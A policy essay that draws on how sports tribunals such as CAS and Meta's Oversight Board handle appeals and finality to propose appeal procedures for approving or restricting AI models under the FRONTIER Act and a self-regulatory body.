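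Correcting that call would have been easy because Galarraga got the next batter out and the game ended. Corrections are usually much harder. If a tribunal had cancelled Forest's penalty at Liverpool a week after the match, it couldn't simply have subtracted a goal. Both teams had played the rest of the match with Forest ahead or the score level at 2–2, and nobody knows what would have happened without the penalty.

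Making results final also keeps teams from litigating every defeat. Fontana and Schleicher describe how basketball's Houston Rockets complained in 2019 that biased refereeing had denied them the previous year's championship. If the NBA could have changed the champion, the Rockets would have had good reason to pursue the claim for years.

Appeals don't always improve accuracy. Suppose a tribunal decides 100 challenged calls afresh and gets 10% of them wrong. Ten calls will be wrong afterwards, however many were wrong before. The appeals reduce errors if the officials had got 20 of the calls wrong, but add errors if they had got only five wrong.

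Sports do make rare exceptions for plain mistakes of fact. In December 2007, a scorer in Atlanta recorded six fouls for Miami's Shaquille O'Neal, who had committed only five, and the error put him out of the game. The NBA ordered a replay of the last 51.9 seconds, which took place three months later, after O'Neal had joined another team. Neither team scored in the replay, so Atlanta won again.

### Appeals that change the next case

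Suspensions affect future matches, so a tribunal can shorten one without replaying a match. In disciplinary appeals, the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) normally re-examines the whole case, including the facts. An NBA player can appeal a suspension of at least 13 games to an outside arbitrator.

Fontana and Schleicher think the NBA should explain its punishments more fully. In the 2020/21 season, it suspended one player for 12 games after he pleaded guilty to a felony, and two others for one game each, one for a headbutt and the other for threatening language towards an official. The league gave little explanation of why the felony deserved a suspension 12 times as long.

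One proposal is for a "Basketball Court", modelled on Meta's Oversight Board. The league would fund the court and appoint its judges, who would serve fixed terms and have to be independent of the league and its teams. The court would choose its cases, explain its decisions in writing and set binding precedents. It could also review referees' interpretations of the rules, but it could not change the result of a game. A team that won its case might instead receive an extra draft pick or more room under the salary cap.

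An appeal that corrected how a rule was interpreted but left the result alone would let the NBA learn from a mistake without reopening the game. An AI appeals body could do the same when an adjudicator had misread a testing standard, by correcting the interpretation for the next developer. But unlike a finished game, a wrongly approved model is still running when the appeal begins, so the appeals body would also need the power to change the result of an approval.

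### The court that sport's governing bodies pay for

The International Olympic Committee (IOC) created the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in 1984. Ten years later, it moved CAS under a separate council after Switzerland's highest court questioned the close ties between CAS and the IOC. By the time of the European challenges to CAS, Olympic committees and sports federations appointed 12 of the council's 20 members. Those 12 chose the other eight, directly or indirectly.

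The council decides who is on the list of arbitrators. In an appeal, each side picks one person from the list, and an official appointed by the council picks the third, who presides. Sports bodies also help fund the court. An athlete challenging a federation therefore appears before a tribunal that federations help run, and often can't compete without agreeing to this arrangement.

Two athletes took the issue to the European Court of Human Rights in *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018). Adrian Mutu, a Romanian footballer, had been ordered to pay Chelsea about €17 million after the club dismissed him for taking cocaine. Claudia Pechstein, a German speed skater, had received a two-year ban over abnormal blood values. The judges held that Pechstein had no real choice about arbitration, so CAS had to give her the guarantees of a fair trial.

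The judges found CAS independent enough by five votes to two. The majority accepted that sports bodies influenced the council, but saw no proof that the arbitrators on the list generally lacked independence. It also noted that governments fund ordinary courts without making them biased. The two dissenters thought the structure itself undermined CAS's independence.

Pechstein did win her complaint that CAS had refused her a public hearing. CAS then changed its rules to let people in disciplinary cases ask for one, but sports bodies kept their majority on the council.

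The swimmer Sun Yang had a public hearing at the Court of Arbitration for Sport in 2019 and received an eight-year ban. Switzerland's highest court overturned the ruling because the presiding arbitrator had posted offensive tweets about Chinese people. A new panel reduced the ban to just over four years. Holding the hearing in public had not prevented the problem with the arbitrator, but a higher court was able to correct it.

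The EU's Court of Justice considered that higher level of review in August 2025, in a case involving RFC Seraing, a Belgian club that FIFA had punished for selling investors a share of players' future transfer fees. CAS upheld the punishment, the Swiss court refused to overturn it, and Belgian courts treated the matter as closed.

The EU judges observed that sports bodies generally impose arbitration on clubs and athletes, as Agence Europe's *National courts have power to review decisions of arbitral tribunals* reports. White & Case's *Court of Justice of the European Union delivers ruling* says the judges accepted that this can be legitimate, for instance because it settles disputes uniformly. But when a ruling concerns sport as an economic activity in the EU, a court in a member state must be able to check it against EU public policy, the union's most basic legal rules. Wolters Kluwer's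 *Res judicata and “Effective Judicial Review” in (Sports) Arbitration* explains that national law can't make the ruling final until a court has checked it.

CAS therefore keeps its jurisdiction, but its rulings are less final. A federation that wins in Switzerland may have to defend the same ruling in an EU country. Wolters Kluwer's *The CJEU’s Judgment in RFC Seraing v. FIFA* criticises the judgment for this, though it says the court made the law clearer.

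Both European courts relied on fair procedure and on review by a real court, and neither required a tribunal with no financial ties to the bodies that use it. In sport, the weaker party is usually the athlete, who at least gets a hearing. An AI tribunal might need more than these safeguards, because the weaker party would be the public, which would normally not take part in the case.

### Meta's Oversight Board

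Meta's Oversight Board comes closer to giving the public a role, because users can ask it to restore a post that Meta removed or to remove one that Meta left up. It accepts only a tiny share of these cases. Meta funds the Board through a trust that it set up in 2019 with $130 million it can't take back.

The Board's rulings on individual posts are binding unless obeying them would break the law, but its policy recommendations are advisory. In 2023 it ordered Meta to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and it recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

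Meta's Oversight Board says the company has fully or partly adopted, or is working on, about three-quarters of its recommendations. That figure counts a minor change to a help page the same as a major policy change. It also leaves out changes Meta makes without consulting the Board. In January 2025, Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the Board later complained that it had acted hastily.

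The Board has also offered to oversee AI. Its experience of handling complaints and publishing its reasons would be useful for disputes about what a chatbot said, but deciding whether a model is safe to release would require technical staff and access that the Board has never needed. A developer that adopted Meta's arrangement could also obey every ruling and still weaken the policy the rulings were based on.

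### What a developer could appeal

Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, an IVO would have to describe its methods, the materials it reviewed and any limits on its access. The developer could respond to the report but not formally appeal its findings. The lack of an appeal is defensible because an IVO couldn't issue orders.

An emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce would have much more force, and the bill gives developers protection against a bad one. The Secretary must normally offer a hearing and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order. If the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing. The order must also state what would end it.

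Suppose the developer receives a provisional order on 1 March and requests a hearing the next day. The Secretary must share all the information behind the order, prove that adequate evidence supports it and decide by 1 April. The provisional order lapses by 8 April unless a final one replaces it. The developer must wait for a final order before asking a federal court whether the evidence was good enough.

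This procedure has two weaknesses. The Secretary decides the appeal against the Secretary's own order, a much closer connection than CAS has to the federations. If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse, the bill seems to allow court review only on constitutional grounds, so a model could be off the market for up to 45 days without a judge ever considering the evidence.

Even so, developers would be better off than they were in 2026, when the government restricted two companies' models and lifted the restrictions after informal negotiations. The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

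Thomas describes a longer process for disputes with a self-regulatory organization (SRO). If the SRO's staff found a violation and the developer disagreed, the two sides would first try to settle. The few disputes that remained would go to formal adjudication, then to the SRO's board, the government supervisor and finally a federal court.

Settlements are quick, but a private settlement sets no precedent for other developers and gives the public no explanation. The SRO should publish at least a summary of each. Its board would include people from rival developers, so only the independent governors should hear appeals.

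| | FRONTIER Act: IVO report | FRONTIER Act: emergency order | Thomas's SRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Yes | Yes, in full only for a final order | Not specified |
| What the public can read | A redacted report | Final orders, renewals and rescissions, with redactions | Not specified |
| Hearing for the developer | No, but it can reply | Yes, before or soon after the order | Settlement talks, then adjudication |
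| Appeal for the public | No | No | Not specified |
| Route to a court | None for the findings | After a final order | After the board and the supervisor |

### What the public could challenge

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require the Under Secretary to review incident reports from developers but make reviewing reports from the public optional. Nobody outside government could demand an assessment or appeal a decision to leave a model available.

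Ordinary administrative law wouldn't help them much. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing lethal injection asked the courts to make the Food and Drug Administration act against unapproved uses of the drugs. The Supreme Court refused, holding that judges should not normally review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

The public would also have trouble finding out what to challenge. A developer could redact an IVO's report to protect trade secrets, security and several other interests, as long as it described and justified each redaction. Federal and participating state officials could ask the Under Secretary to rule within 30 days on a redaction that looked too broad, but journalists and researchers could not. The bill provides no similar procedure for redactions in the annual compliance audits, though regulations might add one.

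Letting anyone appeal any approval would invite the endless disputes that sport avoids. A few accredited groups, such as universities and safety organisations, could have a narrower right to ask an independent reviewer to read a redacted passage in private, or to reopen an approval if there was new evidence. The reviewer could reject weak requests quickly and publish a sentence or two explaining why. The accredited groups would need funding that did not come from developers, and some might still bring cases mainly for publicity.

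### A late release and a permanent harm

Sport makes decisions final partly because nobody can undo what has already happened. For AI, this argument applies mainly to approvals, since a developer can release a wrongly refused model later but can't recall weights it has published. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would also cover modified versions of a banned model, but people who already had copies could ignore an order, especially abroad.

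The difference matters most while an appeal is pending. Let *p* be the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe before the appeal ends, *H* the size of the harm, *c* the daily cost of delay to the developer and its users, and *t* the length of the appeal in days. Keeping the model off the market is worthwhile when

*pH* > *ct*.

If a catastrophe would cause $20 billion in harm and blocking a model costs $5 million a day, a 40-day appeal costs $200 million. The model should then stay blocked if the chance of catastrophe is above 1%. With a 20-day appeal, that threshold would fall to 0.5%. Fast appeals therefore help the public as well as the developer, because they make it reasonable to block a model on weaker evidence.

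The FRONTIER Act handles this fairly well, since an order stays in force during a court case unless the judge suspends it. The bill has no matching delay for approvals because developers don't need approval to release a model. A law that did require approval could add a short waiting period, perhaps two weeks, before a developer published the weights of a highly capable model. Anyone with the right to challenge the approval would have to do so during that period, while a reversal could still prevent the harm.

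An adjudicator should also be able to reconsider an approval if new evidence emerges after the waiting period. Refusals should expire, so that an adjudicator can't block a model indefinitely by doing nothing. A developer that wins its appeal could get its fees back and go to the front of the queue for its next assessment. Full compensation for lost sales would be fairer to the developer, but an adjudicator that had to pay it might be afraid to refuse anything.
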